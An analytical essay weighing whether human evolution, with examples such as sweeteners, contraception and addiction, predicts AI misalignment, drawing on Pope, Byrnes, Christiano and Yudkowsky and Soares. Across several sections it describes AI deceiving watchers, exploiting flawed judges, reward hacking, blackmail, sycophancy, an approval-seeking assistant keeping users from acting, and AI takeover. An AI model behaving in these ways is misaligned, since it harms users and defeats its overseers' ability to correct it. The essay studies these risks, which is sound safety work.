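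Obesity can also make it harder to conceive, for example by disrupting ovulation. The evidence about processed food itself is weaker. Among the men in Copenhagen who were given more energy than they needed, Preston and colleagues measured about 15% less of a hormone that stimulates sperm production after the ultra-processed diet than after the unprocessed one. The share of sperm that could swim was 13 percentage points lower, but this difference was no longer statistically significant after they corrected for the number of outcomes tested. Louie adds that three weeks is shorter than the time it takes to produce sperm. The ultra-processed diet also had twenty times as much added sugar, so processing may not be the cause.

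These effects matter less when people want small families. A couple who want two children will usually still have two if they take a year to conceive instead of six months. A couple who never limited their births would have about one fewer child if the same delay were repeated over twenty years. Overeating probably lowers fitness today, but by much less than the decision to stop at two children.

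### The dispute over sucralose

Yudkowsky and Soares present sucralose as a departure from what evolution favoured. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* argues that they have this backwards. Evolution favoured reproduction, and calories were only a means to it. Where food is plentiful, a sweet tooth makes people fat, which harms their health and fertility, so a sweetener without calories is more of a correction towards what evolution favoured. The reviewer also doubts that anyone has starved, or failed to have children, because of too much sucralose.

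These two inferences need different evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares need only show that people pursue sweetness for itself and will take it without the nourishment. The popularity of diet drinks shows this well enough, whether or not the drinks do any harm. But the example then supports only the conclusion that a drive can attach to a cue instead of the thing the cue stood for, and doesn't show that the results will be disastrous.

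The reviewer's argument also requires that people who use sweeteners eat less overall, and that being slimmer leaves them with more surviving descendants. The first is uncertain. The World Health Organization advised against using sweeteners for weight control in 2023 because it found no long-term benefit. The second is plausible, but the effect is probably small for the reasons just given. Even if both are true, people drink diet soda because they want to be slim or healthy, and the benefit to their evolutionary fitness is incidental.

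The reviewer's argument about starvation is stronger. People have many drives, such as hunger, and the reviewer argues that these compete and keep any one of them from taking over. There is also good evidence that animals do not rely on taste alone. In 2008 Ivan de Araujo and colleagues studied mice that lacked a gene needed to taste sweetness. The mice still learned to prefer sugar water to plain water, but they learned no such preference for the calorie-free sweetener sucralose, so their bodies could evidently detect the energy in the sugar.

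Yudkowsky and Soares think tastes like the one for sucralose were very hard to foresee, but Falk Lieder, in a comment on *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, thinks they were predictable. The answer depends on what the observer knows. Sucralose could hardly have been predicted from the foragers' diet alone, but someone who knew that the tongue detects sweetness by the shape of a molecule could have guessed that molecules other than sugar would taste sweet.

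Yudkowsky and Soares apply the same reasoning to AI. In a passage quoted in *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they expect an AI trained to get cheerful responses from users to invent interactions that the AI likes even more. The reviewer objects that living things mostly have normal preferences, such as people liking ice cream and not jet fuel. That is true, and new favourites do tend to resemble old ones, but the resemblance is in the features that the drive responds to, as with sucralose, which resembles sugar only in taste.

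### Drugs that reduce appetite

People can also change the drive itself. Steven Byrnes, in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, gives the example of people who dislike their hunger and take Ozempic, a drug that reduces appetite by imitating a gut hormone. In a large trial published in 2021, adults who took its active ingredient, semaglutide, lost about 15% of their weight in 68 weeks, compared with about 2% for those on a placebo. This effect is far larger than the differences between diets in the feeding trials.

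Ozempic probably moves behaviour back towards evolutionary fitness in someone whose weight prevents ovulation or threatens an early death. It could do the opposite in someone who is already thin, because women who eat too little stop ovulating. Byrnes lists Ozempic with hormonal birth control, which overrides a different part of people's evolved biology and lowers their fitness. People use both for other reasons, such as looking good, staying healthy or keeping a career, and the effect on fitness depends on whether those aims happen to agree with it.

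### Drugs, games and companions

Addictive drugs are the closest human equivalent to the beetle's bottle, since they act on the brain's reward system without any food, partner or friend being present. A minority of people become addicted. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that 292 million people used an illegal drug in 2022 and that 64 million, a little over 1% of people aged 15 to 64, had a drug use disorder. Some of them lose their jobs, families or lives, so the switch in their behaviour can be large and affect many parts of life.

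Even then it is often reversible. The sociologist Lee Robins studied American soldiers after they returned from Vietnam, where about a fifth had become addicted to heroin or other opiates. Only about 5% of the addicted men became addicted again in their first year back, and about 12% within three years. The drug was still available in America, but almost everything else about their lives had changed.

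Video games have a less severe effect, and most players fit them around the rest of their lives. In 2021, Matthew Stevens and colleagues pooled surveys from many countries and estimated that about 3% of people had a gaming disorder, or 2% if they counted only the studies with better samples.

AI companions are too new for us to know whether people will give up human company for them. Character.AI, a service whose chatbots play characters, reported 20,000 queries a second, which alarmed Byrnes, but heavy use does not show that this is happening. In a 2025 survey of about 1,000 teenagers by Common Sense Media, an American charity, roughly half used AI companions regularly, and about a third found the conversations at least as satisfying as those with friends. But most users spent more time with friends than with AI companions.

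### Whether technology moves towards direct reward

Byrnes says that ice cream, video games, social media, television, virtual friends and fentanyl all "hit our innate drives harder and more directly" than what came before. He suspects that culture often drifts this way when it has enough time and technology. But he notes that plenty of people do not want to take cocaine, even though it would be intensely rewarding, and he thinks our deepest values still centre on other people because technology cannot yet satisfy social instincts very well. He worries that virtual friends might change that.

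Ice cream stimulates the taste for sweetness more strongly than most natural foods do, while sucralose stimulates it without supplying calories. Stronger products tend to lead people to consume too much of something useful, but products that leave out the useful part can separate the drive from its target altogether.

The list also includes only examples that fit the pattern. It leaves out vaccines and clean water, which did more to help human survival than any of these products did to harm it. People sometimes give up a direct reward, too. About 42% of American adults smoked in 1965, compared with little more than a tenth now. Fentanyl is a poor example of people seeking a stronger reward, since it spread partly because it is easy to smuggle, and many users took it without knowing.

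Still, there is good reason to expect some drift, because companies earn more from products that people find hard to stop consuming, and they can test thousands of versions to find them. The drift is clearest in the products on offer. People's choices among them depend on price, law, habit and their other wishes, and the evidence on addiction suggests that most people resist the most direct rewards most of the time.

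### Why food may differ from contraception

On the test of *direction*, food is like the walker whose net gain rises and then falls. More food helps a hungry person survive and have children, and becomes harmful only past some point. Contraception, by contrast, breaks the link between sex and births altogether.

The *shape* is gradual too, in individuals as well as in national averages. People gain weight little by little, whereas having a third child is a discrete change. When the menu changed in Hall's trial, participants kept eating three meals a day, but they ate a little too quickly and took in about a fifth more energy. The change is narrow in *breadth*, since overeating doesn't affect most of a person's life. As for *growth*, American obesity nearly tripled in 36 years, but the harm to any one body is partly self-limiting, and drugs can now reduce it.

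Processed food therefore fits the idea of gradual drift fairly well, while contraception fits a modest version of the idea of a switch in behaviour. Severe addiction also looks like a switch, but it affects only a small share of people, and many of them recover.

The likely reason for the difference is that hunger includes a check on whether the body has received energy, as the mice that could not taste sweetness showed. Someone who lived on diet soda would be ravenous by the evening. Sexual desire has no such check, so it does not grow stronger when a year of sex produces no pregnancy. Ancestral humans did not need one, because sex led to children often enough without it.

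## Whether AI training resembles natural selection

The contrast between food and contraception matters for AI only if training gives an AI its motives roughly as natural selection gave people theirs. This is the third premise of the argument from evolution. Some objections to this premise, if correct, would mean that the human case is not evidence about AI at all. Others would weaken only the case for gradual drift or only the case for a switch in behaviour.

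### A fast learner inside a slow process

The AI researcher Quintin Pope argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) that evolution shaped human behaviour only indirectly. "Sharp left turn" is Soares's term for a sudden rise in an AI's abilities after which it no longer behaves well. On Pope's account, evolution built brains with circuits that reward some experiences and punish others, and each brain then learned without supervision over a lifetime. If a person learned to want something useless for fitness, nothing corrected them, and the only consequence was that other people's genes became slightly more common. Gradient descent, by contrast, adjusts the AI model itself after every batch of examples.

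Pope estimates that if a brain makes two updates a second and a generation lasts 20 years, each person's brain makes about 1.2 billion updates for every one that evolution makes to the species. When other animals die, nearly everything their brains have learned is lost, but humans pass knowledge on through culture. Even if only one part in 10,000 of what each generation learns survives, information accumulates through culture about 100,000 times as fast as through genes. Pope thinks this fully explains the sudden rise in human abilities, so there is no need to suppose that capable minds generally outpace the process that made them.

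To repeat the human case, a developer would have to build a learner whose reward did not include the developer's aims, give it about a billion times as much optimisation as the process training it, and then leave it alone. Pope compares this to a carmaker fitting landmines as hubcaps. This would also waste computation. One experimental method used 10 to 40 times as much computation on an inner learning loop, and later researchers got about the same performance after removing almost all of that loop's computation.

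Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, questions why the ratio has to be in the billions in *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn* (2023). In his view, the inner learner only has to be better at the relevant tasks than the process meant to control it, whether or not anyone built that learner on purpose. He also disputes that evolution placed no check on people. Cultures that greatly reduce births, such as monastic orders, used to limit their own size, and he thinks this check worked better when cultures changed slowly.

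Pope and Mowshowitz also disagree about how much the human case can teach us. Someone might initially think there is a 20% chance that trained minds generally tend to make a sharp left turn. If humans were certain to make one given this tendency, and could not have made one without it, the human case would raise that estimate to 100%. Pope thinks the two-level structure of evolution made the human turn nearly certain either way, which would leave the estimate at about 20%. If the turn was still certain given the tendency but had a 50% chance of happening without it, the estimate would rise to 33%.

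Mowshowitz points out that if civilisation had taken millions of years to develop, and people had consciously aimed at fitness, it would be crazy not to find this reassuring. What did happen must therefore be at least slightly worrying. The logic is sound, but Pope replies that such a world was close to impossible, so people learn little from not seeing it. Nobody can estimate the 50% with much confidence from a single case, so a modest increase in worry seems about right.

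Pope's figures concern how fast abilities grow, but a change of regime can happen whether they grow quickly or slowly. The couple who stopped at two children once they had contraception would have done the same if contraception had taken a thousand years to spread. The figures therefore weaken only the fastest version of the regime-change reading, in which new options arrive before developers can respond to them.

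### How finely each process can shape a mind

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) raise a related objection about control. They point out that selection can change only the genome, which contains nothing an organism learns during its life, while gradient descent can change every number in a neural network. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work with AI.

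The two processes also differ in how much information they can store. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, another page of their book's supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares write that the human genome's 3 billion DNA bases hold about 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive, and that selection on human ancestors could add only a handful of bits per generation. Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion adjustable numbers. At two bytes each, they take up 810 gigabytes, more than a thousand times as much as the genome.

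Barnett and colleagues conclude that gradient descent is more like learning in a human brain than like evolution, and that what people learn is fairly predictable. For example, someone who grows up where everybody condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too. This example is less reassuring given that medieval merchants under the Church's ban on interest devised currency contracts that disguised it while keeping to the wording of the ban.

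Yudkowsky and Soares accept that gradient descent has finer control than natural selection but think this makes matters worse. Human ancestors benefited from looking like good friends. A complete guide to faking friendship would not fit into a few genes, so selection produced people who really cared about their friends, which was simpler. Gradient descent has room for a huge number of separate patterns of friendly conversation, so the simpler solution is less necessary. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* argues that an AI can imitate friendliness without becoming friendly, just as it can learn to predict what drunk people say without getting drunk.

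Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that gradient descent also has some bias towards simple solutions. Only research on neural networks can settle how strong that bias is, because the human case provides no information about it.

Developers have finer control over an AI than natural selection had over humans, which mainly weakens the case for gradual drift. Developers who can adjust every parameter should be able to remove most of the errors that show up in ordinary use. The case for a switch in behaviour is weakened less, because an AI that relies on many separate patterns could behave perfectly in every situation its developers tested and still have no suitable pattern for one they did not foresee.

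### Long chains of reasoning

Newer training methods bring back part of the two-level structure. Reasoning models, which companies began to release in late 2024, write out their reasoning, often at length, before they answer, and developers reward them when the final answer is right. A commenter on Pope's essay suggests that very long chains of reasoning on hard problems come close to meeting his conditions. Within a chain, the model tries ideas and drops the ones that fail. If developers check only the answer, they don't correct the model until the chain ends, and the model then loses most of what it worked out, as an animal loses what it learned when it dies.

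Another reader replies that two differences remain. Developers can reward or penalise the reasoning steps a model writes, whereas evolution cannot copy an animal's experiences into its offspring's genes. A model also begins each chain of reasoning with what it has already learned about human values. But the reader expects developers to give up the first advantage, because human language is not the best medium for every problem and developers will face pressure to let models reason in a form that people cannot read.

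If each word counts as a step, a model that writes 50,000 words for a single reward would take 50,000 unsupervised steps per correction, compared with 1.2 billion in Pope's estimate for people. Reinforcement learning on reasoning has therefore narrowed the difference between evolution and AI training, but most of that difference remains.

This kind of training somewhat strengthens both readings, gradual drift and a switch in behaviour. A reward for the right answer also rewards cheating that goes unnoticed, which can leave the model with a slightly wrong motive. The longer a model works unsupervised, the more chances it has to come across an option its developers never considered.

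### A lifetime as a training run

Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is too unlike AI training to support detailed predictions. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, he proposes a different way of matching parts of evolution to parts of AI training.

| Humans | AI |
|---|---|
| The genome | The program code for training and running a model |
| Learning during a lifetime | Training the model |
| How an adult thinks and acts | The trained model |
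| Evolution | At most, an automated search for good settings |

The comparison between evolution and gradient descent is stronger if genes, rather than learning, specify much of the adult mind, because evolution then shaped that mind more directly. In reply to CuriousApe11's question *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (2023), Byrnes notes that some psychologists, including Steven Pinker and Tooby and Cosmides, give learning a smaller role than he does. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares are closer to their view.

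If a lifetime is a training run, a forager and an office worker are two systems that learned from different data. Pope uses this comparison to reject the usual description of humans as a system that evolution trained in one environment and then released into another. On his view, the differences between foragers and modern people show what happens when a fresh copy of the same design learns from new data. Such differences are to be expected, he argues, and reveal little about how one trained system will behave when its situation changes.

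Mowshowitz finds this no more comforting, because it would mean that an AI's aims depend heavily on the details of its data and training conditions, which companies change with every new model.

Pope's argument also fits some of the human evidence poorly, because many people first encountered new options as adults. Many women who were already thirty when the pill went on sale took it. The American soldiers who became addicted to heroin in Vietnam had grown up without easy access to it. Pope could answer that adult brains keep learning from new rewards, which is true, but so would an AI that keeps learning while it is in use.

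The argument therefore weakens both readings for AI systems that stop learning when training ends, but weakens them much less for systems that keep learning. Mowshowitz adds that individual people make small sharp left turns all the time, when they are in situations very different from those they learned in and know they have the means.

### The story of Ev

Byrnes then replaces evolution with a fictional designer named Ev, a demigod with great skill and limited foresight. She creates humans 100,000 years ago and wants each of them to have roughly as much inclusive fitness as possible, given what everyone else is doing. She gives them brains that learn and chooses their drives, such as an aversion to injury and a liking for sweet food that depends on hunger. She watches a few groups living in Africa, adjusts the design until they do well, then leaves and returns in 2025.

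Ev is like a developer who chooses an AI's rewards and learning method and then lets it work by itself. Much of what she finds surprises her. Some people care intensely about where Jupiter is in the sky or which tattoos they have. Some dislike how their attention works and take Adderall, a stimulant, to change it. She gave people a drive for novelty so that they would explore their surroundings, but they now stay indoors and explore the landscapes of video games. People in Africa already had a few drugs and methods of contraception when she tested her design, which gave her some warning, but she could not have guessed the details.

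Byrnes refuses to say whether Ev should be pleased with the result, because she is a fictional character and several different aims would have led her to the same design. The example matters for AI because Ev knew the drives and the learning method in full and still could not predict what people would do.

The self-generated distribution shift still applies under this comparison because it comes from what people do with their drives, whatever process supplied them. Byrnes traces it to people's combined ability to come up with ideas, judge which ones make sense, and build further ideas on those. A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics, though nobody had taught them anything. Similarly, humans went from stone tools to nuclear weapons over the past 100,000 years without being given bigger brains or outside lessons.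 Each invention changed the situations in which people's drives operated. When other animals surprise Ev, the cause is usually external, such as a colder climate or the arrival of another species.

Byrnes thinks Pope's account of culture is incomplete. Pope emphasises that people pass ideas on, which language models also do. But a community that passed on ideas without discarding the bad ones would mostly spread nonsense. In January 2025, Byrnes judged that released models could make little lasting progress in discarding bad ideas and building on good ones without human help. AI now does a growing share of the research at leading AI companies, so that judgement is at least partly out of date, and the shift he warned about is closer.

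Developers may also foresee more than Ev did. A commenter on Byrnes's review argues that she gave people only a few crude drives, whereas a language model learns from millions of personal anecdotes, many court rulings and thousands of philosophy books. This broader training should make the model's errors smaller, but it does not prevent the distribution shift, because existing texts can contain little about options nobody has invented yet.

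The story of Ev fits both readings, because a change in circumstances can make an old error more harmful and can also create the option that triggers a switch in behaviour.

### Concepts that evolution could not use

Natural selection could not have produced people who deliberately pursued inclusive fitness, because our ancestors had no concept of it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers this a notable difference from AI in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* Language models learn from a vast amount of human text early in their training, and they need to understand concepts such as honesty and helpfulness to predict it. Developers can then use those concepts when they train the models to behave well.

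Carlsmith adds that researchers often find representations inside models that people can recognise, although he warns that recognisable ones are more likely to be noticed. He also observes that misbehaving models mostly seem to pursue goals humans can understand, such as completing a task.

As Carlsmith acknowledges, an AI can understand a concept without being motivated by it. People who have studied Hamilton's work on inclusive fitness don't try to have as many descendants as they can. The comparison only partly applies to AI, because those people learned about fitness after their motives had formed, and nothing rewarded them for acting on it. A language model, by contrast, already understands honesty while developers are still rewarding and penalising its behaviour.

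Grandchildren are a better test of whether humans failed to evolve a desire for genetic fitness only because they had no concept of it. Ancestral humans could recognise and count their grandchildren, whose number is a far closer proxy for fitness than sweetness or sex. Yet selection did not produce people who want as many grandchildren as possible, so the missing concept was not the only obstacle. Acting on such a wish requires planning decades ahead, which may have been beyond our ancestors, and perhaps no small genetic change could have created the wish. Gradient descent may be less limited by this last obstacle, because it changes the network directly, not through genes.

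Language models also learn concepts that developers don't want them to act on. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that training data do not clearly separate helping people from getting them to say it helped. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of language models on human feedback, accepts a similar point in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He expects an AI to learn an accurate model of the world more robustly than a habit of being nice. Ratings always contain some mistakes, so an AI that predicts how people produce them will score better than one that is just nice.

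The regime-change reading depends heavily on which concept the motive attaches to. Sucralose can satisfy a taste for sweetness, but not a wish for nourishment in someone who knows what it is. Similarly, an AI that wanted to help people and understood what helping them involves would reject many options that only looked helpful. The remaining risk would be closer to a small error in its aim, such as a slightly mistaken idea of what helps. If it wanted approval instead, it could get approval without helping anyone once it had enough power.

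### Breeding as a closer comparison

Christiano thinks the most important difference between AI training and natural selection is that developers choose what to train for, and he considers animal breeding a better comparison. Sotala used a breeder of pale moths to question what selection favours, but Christiano uses breeding to consider how much control a breeder has. If people had bred humans to be friendly and willing to accept correction, he thinks humans would quite likely have both traits across the present range of human behaviour. If the cleverest of these friendly humans kept running the breeding programme carefully, he thinks it might not fail until humans were very far beyond their current abilities.

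Dogs offer some support for this. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* notes that dogs have smaller adrenal glands than wolves and lower resting levels of cortisol, a stress hormone. Seeing human faces also triggers a strong response in dogs of oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding. Many modern breeds hardly ever attack people unprompted. The essay argues that AI developers have an advantage over parents because they can choose what to reward. A child's brain comes with fixed rewards, and some of them encourage bad behaviour, as when bullying feels good.

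Developers can also create situations in training before an AI meets them in use, as Pope points out in *My objections to “We’re all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*. The ancestral environment had no ice cream, so evolution could not select against wanting it, whereas developers can penalise an AI for wanting things it should not. But they can do this only for temptations they think of.

The philosophy paper *The Selfish Machine* describes AI development as domestication. It argues that selection becomes less Darwinian as intelligent agents take more control of it, so even ruthless competition between companies might not favour selfish AI systems. Yudkowsky and Soares take the opposite view in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*. They think developers act more like natural selection than like engineers, because developers know what behaviour they want but not which inner structures produce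 it.

A breeder has the same problem, because he can select only on what he observes. Suppose 10% of a group of dogs are always gentle, 30% are gentle only when someone is watching, and 60% bite regardless, and that puppies always take after their parents. A breeder who removes every dog he sees biting is left with one always-gentle dog for every three that behave only when he watches. Repeating the same test in later generations doesn't change that ratio. If he also used hidden cameras to catch and remove a fifth of the deceptive dogs in each generation, about three quarters of the group would be always gentle after ten generations. Imperfect checks can therefore greatly reduce deceptive behaviour if they catch at least some of what ordinary tests miss.

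The essay on breeding also describes how successful dog breeding could end badly. Dogs with superhuman intelligence might replace people with ideal owners, who would love them and play with them more than any human could. The dogs would have passed every test their breeders gave them, and their behaviour would switch only once they could create these owners.

Christiano responds to this kind of worry in his list of disagreements with Yudkowsky. He argues that developers will not have to rely on good behaviour lasting through a drastic jump from low to high intelligence, because they can keep training as intelligence gradually increases. This makes a sudden failure less likely if new options also appear gradually. But new options can appear quickly without any change in intelligence, as the contraceptive pill did within a few years.

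The comparison with breeding therefore weakens the case for gradual drift in any behaviour that developers can observe, because they can keep selecting against the error. It weakens the case for a switch in behaviour only when developers can present the AI with the relevant options, or something close to them, before the AI finds them itself.

### The gap between learning and correction

*A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* (2025) suggests that several of these objections concern "slack", meaning how far a learner can go before an outer process corrects it. Evolution gave each brain a lifetime of slack, and the only feedback at the end was a noisy measure of reproductive success. Ev gave humanity 100,000 years. A developer who rates every answer a model gives leaves it very little slack, while an AI that chose its own data and changed its own learning process would have a great deal.

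The essay proposes measuring slack by counting the unsupervised computations between rewarded actions. It also suggests training one agent with frequent feedback and another with sparse feedback, then comparing how well their good behaviour carries over to a new situation.

Frequent correction works very well against a small angle, even if nobody fixes the angle itself. The walker in the earlier example, who was 10° off course, had a net loss of 88.5 after walking 400 units. If someone puts the walker back on the right line after every 40 units, each stretch causes damage of only 4.8, so the total damage is 48 and the net gain is 346.

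For the couple who gain access to contraception, when correction happens matters more than how often. Even a thousand checks would find nothing wrong if they all came before contraception arrived. One check afterwards would reveal the change, but whether it came in time would depend on how quickly the harm became irreversible. Low slack therefore weakens the small-angle reading, but it weakens the regime-change reading only if supervision continues after the AI has new options and while people can still intervene.

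A commenter on *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* doubts that slack divides optimists from pessimists. The commenter says optimists would change their minds if they thought training left a lot of slack, but learning that it leaves little would not reassure pessimists, because they doubt that people can use the opportunity for correction well, or will choose to. Christiano partly shares the doubt about whether people will choose to use it. He thinks companies will probably be able to build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so they will not have to solve it until it is too late.

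How well people can correct an AI depends on how well they can judge its work. Christiano argues that in almost every field of research and development, checking a result is much easier than producing it. Pope is less optimistic. In his exchange with Mowshowitz below the *Response*, he describes a model that improves by producing many answers and training on those that a judge scores highest. A model can improve a great deal this way in chess, where the rules always show who won, but in most fields the scores eventually stop tracking quality. Pope remarks that if there were an easy, reliable way to tell which of two scientific theories or military strategies was better, the world would look extremely different.

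Mowshowitz infers that the model will learn to exploit whatever mistakes the judge makes, and that later rounds of training will amplify them. This supports both the gradual drift and the switch readings. Repeated training on the scores of a slightly biased judge pushes the model steadily in the wrong direction. But if some rare kind of answer fools the judge completely, a model that finds it can stop doing the task altogether.

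People also have to be present when the AI does something new. Byrnes doesn't expect the close human involvement of early 2025 to continue, because an AI running a company would have to keep working things out in fields where nobody had tested it. He is not much reassured by testing before release either, because he is still very uncertain about what humanity will do in future, despite having seen a great deal of human behaviour and knowing his own mind directly.

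### Whether anyone can test the comparison

Barnett and colleagues' more basic objection is that the argument from evolution cannot be tested. If a theory of how AI systems acquire motives predicts disaster from future superintelligence but makes no definite predictions about earlier systems, no observation could count against it before superintelligence arrives. They add that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee how easily developers would get language models to behave in a friendly way, and then said their theory had been compatible with this all along.

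The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lists evidence from existing models, including blackmail by Claude Opus 4 and an update that made ChatGPT extremely flattering. Yudkowsky and Soares think such cases reveal alien drives. Barnett and colleagues answer that blackmail and flattery are very human failings, and that they are rare in AI systems. They compare suspicion of friendly AI to worrying that a colleague who brings in homemade cookies has poisoned them. But people trust a colleague partly because they know how human beings usually turn out, and the dispute is about whether AI systems turn out similarly.

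A commenter on a repost of *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* argues that some failures may not appear until systems are very capable, so sound reasoning can justify concern before anyone observes them. This is a fair reply to the demand for direct evidence, but it doesn't justify counting only the evidence that supports the concern. Carlsmith observes that people who worry about alignment often treat each incident of bad behaviour as a sign that the problem is hard, without treating good behaviour in unfamiliar situations as a sign that it is easier.

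The complaint applies much more strongly to the regime-change reading than to the small-angle reading. If the small-angle reading is right, today's systems should already show a constant error, whereas testing the latest model can't rule out a switch at some unspecified higher level of intelligence. But the mechanism behind the couple's switch doesn't require great intelligence. Researchers can train a weak model on a few options, give it a new one that satisfies the proxy but not the target, and see which it chooses. They can therefore already test a version of the regime-change reading that specifies which option should cause the switch.

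### What has to carry over

Even if AI training differs from evolution in every respect that Pope and Barnett describe, including having no genome and no billion-to-one ratio, either the gradual-drift reading or the switch reading could still be right about AI. This is because each reading depends on a shorter list of features.

For the small-angle reading to apply:

- Training must leave the AI with a motive that is slightly wrong even in familiar situations.
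- The error must survive further training and correction as the AI becomes more powerful.
- More power must increase the harm from the error faster than it increases the benefits.

For the regime-change reading to apply:

- The AI's motive must attach to something that matched the makers' aims only across the options that training covered, as approval might.
- The AI must gain an option that satisfies this motive without serving those aims, whether it invents the option or someone else supplies it.
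- No other motive may hold the AI back, as hunger would hold back a person who tried to live on diet soda.
- Developers must fail to notice the switch, or to reverse it, before the harm becomes permanent.

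## What each reading predicts for AI with new options

If AI systems err like the walker who is always 10° off course, measurements of weak systems should roughly predict what strong ones do. If they are more like the couple who gained access to contraception, their behaviour changes only when they find a better way to satisfy their proxy. The two readings predict different results when developers change an AI's capability, options or training.

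| Observation | Small-angle reading | Regime-change reading |
|---|---|---|
| Tests on familiar options | A slight error that careful measurement can find | Possibly no error at all |
| More capability, same options | The error does steadily more harm | Little change |
| A new option, same capability | More harm if the option extends the AI's reach | A switch if the option satisfies the proxy better |
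| More training on familiar cases | The error shrinks | No visible effect |

Developers could therefore tell the readings apart by changing capability and options one at a time. They can't completely separate capability from options, because a more capable AI can invent options for itself.

### An assistant that wants approval

Suppose a company trains an AI assistant on users' ratings, and 1,000 users ask it about their business plans. Each user launches their plan only if the assistant predicts a profit. The plans' true results are spread evenly from a loss of $10,000 to a gain of $10,000, so honest advice leads 500 users to launch and earns them $2.5 million in total. The company then lets the assistant remember everything each user has told it, which gives it a new way to win approval.

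On the small-angle reading, the assistant mostly wants users to do well but slightly prefers to please them. Without a memory, it overstates each plan's profit by $200. Ten users launch plans they should have dropped, losing an average of $100 each. With a memory, the assistant cares no more about pleasing people than before, but it can word its praise in the way each user finds most convincing, so the overstatement grows to $2,000. As a result, 100 users launch bad plans and lose an average of $1,000 each. The overstatement is ten times as large and the total losses are a hundred times as large, although users are still $2.4 million better off overall. If the overstatement reached $10,000, every user would launch and the losses would cancel out the gains. The company could anticipate this if it first tested weaker memories and found overstatements of $400 and then $800.

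On the regime-change reading, the assistant's only goal is approval. Honest advice gets an average rating of 8 out of 10, while flattery gets 7 because users who lose money come back to complain. The assistant therefore gives honest advice, and its record is better than the first assistant's. Once it has a memory, it finds it can keep users happily refining their plans for months. These conversations are rated 9, because users who never launch their plans have no failures to complain about. The 500 good plans never launch, and the whole $2.5 million is lost.

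A company that compared the two assistants before adding the memory would have picked the second one. Trying a weaker memory might not have helped either, because if endless planning had earned only 7.9, the assistant would have gone on giving honest advice. The company needed to know the highest rating an unhelpful conversation could earn, which ordinary tests don't measure.

A second motive could prevent the switch. Suppose the assistant also cares enough about users' profits to value honest advice 3 points more. Honest advice then scores 11, and endless planning cannot beat it because ratings stop at 10. A modest concern for users can be enough when the proxy has a maximum, but may not be when an AI can increase its reward without limit.

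### Soares's stronger claim

Soares expects that an AI that cared about goodness only as people care about genetic fitness would leave a future with little good in it. He reasons that the best option by any measure tends to be extreme, and that two similar measures can differ greatly at the extremes. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Yudkowsky predict that such an AI would invent things that are to friendliness what birth control is to fitness. They add that people have accepted every technology that offered them more of what they like. This claim is too strong, since many people refuse cocaine or have given up smoking.

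The claim requires that the AI optimise extremely hard and care about something other than what people want. It doesn't require a sudden switch, since the walker ended up with a net loss without one.

Yudkowsky and Soares defend the premise about extreme optimisation in *If current AIs are mostly weird in extreme cases, what's the problem?*, another page of the supplement. Almost everything people eat today would have been extreme by their ancestors' standards. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligent AI would constantly face options that unfamiliar. They also quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell's warning that a system that optimises only some of the variables will often push the others to extreme values.

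How much a slight error in an AI's values matters depends on whether returns diminish. Suppose people value art and friendship equally, an AI values art 1% more, and it has 100 units of resources to divide between them. If every unit does as much good as the last, the AI spends all 100 on art. If the benefit of art and of friendship each grows with the square root of the spending on it, the AI spends about 50.5 on art and 49.5 on friendship, which is close to the even split people would have chosen.

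Carlsmith finds the usual arguments for this premise, including Russell's, too loose. He points out that they also seem to imply that slight differences between people's values would lead to disaster, which is hard to believe. But he grants that AI systems differ from people far more than people differ from each other.

Yudkowsky argued in a 2009 essay that a small error in values can ruin everything, an idea known as the fragility of value. He imagined a mind with all human values except a dislike of repetition. Such a mind might find the best possible day and repeat it for ever. He and Soares don't expect this particular outcome, because engineers who could build in all the other values could almost certainly fix the omission.

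Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, replies that the example shows only what happens when a value is missing altogether. A child drawing a face from memory might leave out the nose, and the result would not be a normal face. Image models that learn from photographs hardly ever do this, and Grace expects an AI that learns values from examples to make similarly small errors. People's values also differ somewhat, so each person must be able to tolerate some difference from their own. Nobody knows how much difference is tolerable, or how closely training can match an AI's values to a person's.

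But an image model is designed to produce a typical face. An AI that optimised hard for human values would be more like a system searching for the most face-like image possible, and a small flaw in its idea of a face could dominate the result. Grace's evidence is therefore more reassuring about AI systems that imitate or judge than about those that maximise. Yudkowsky now puts less weight on near misses. In a comment that Carlsmith quotes, he says current methods are too crude to achieve even a near miss, and he expects an AI's values to be roughly right in training but to have their maximum somewhere quite different.

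### Whether caring a little would be enough

Horses survived the car because some people like them, even though most people keep none. An AI that took over the world might similarly spare humanity if it cared about people even slightly. Soares rejects this hope in *But why would the AI kill us?*, writing that making a highly capable AI care a tiny bit about people is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem.

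Christiano disagrees in the comments. He estimates that an AI would gain only between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing everyone, so even a tiny preference for keeping people alive would outweigh the gain. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and human societies spend far more than that on many causes, including protecting the environment and honouring gods that most outsiders don't believe in. He still puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at around 50%, because AI systems might fight each other, make threats, or have a slight preference against humans.

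Soares grants that an AI might well care a little about something like humans. But he expects it to replace them with an improved imitation, much as people who want to preserve nature might remove the suffering of wild animals if they could.

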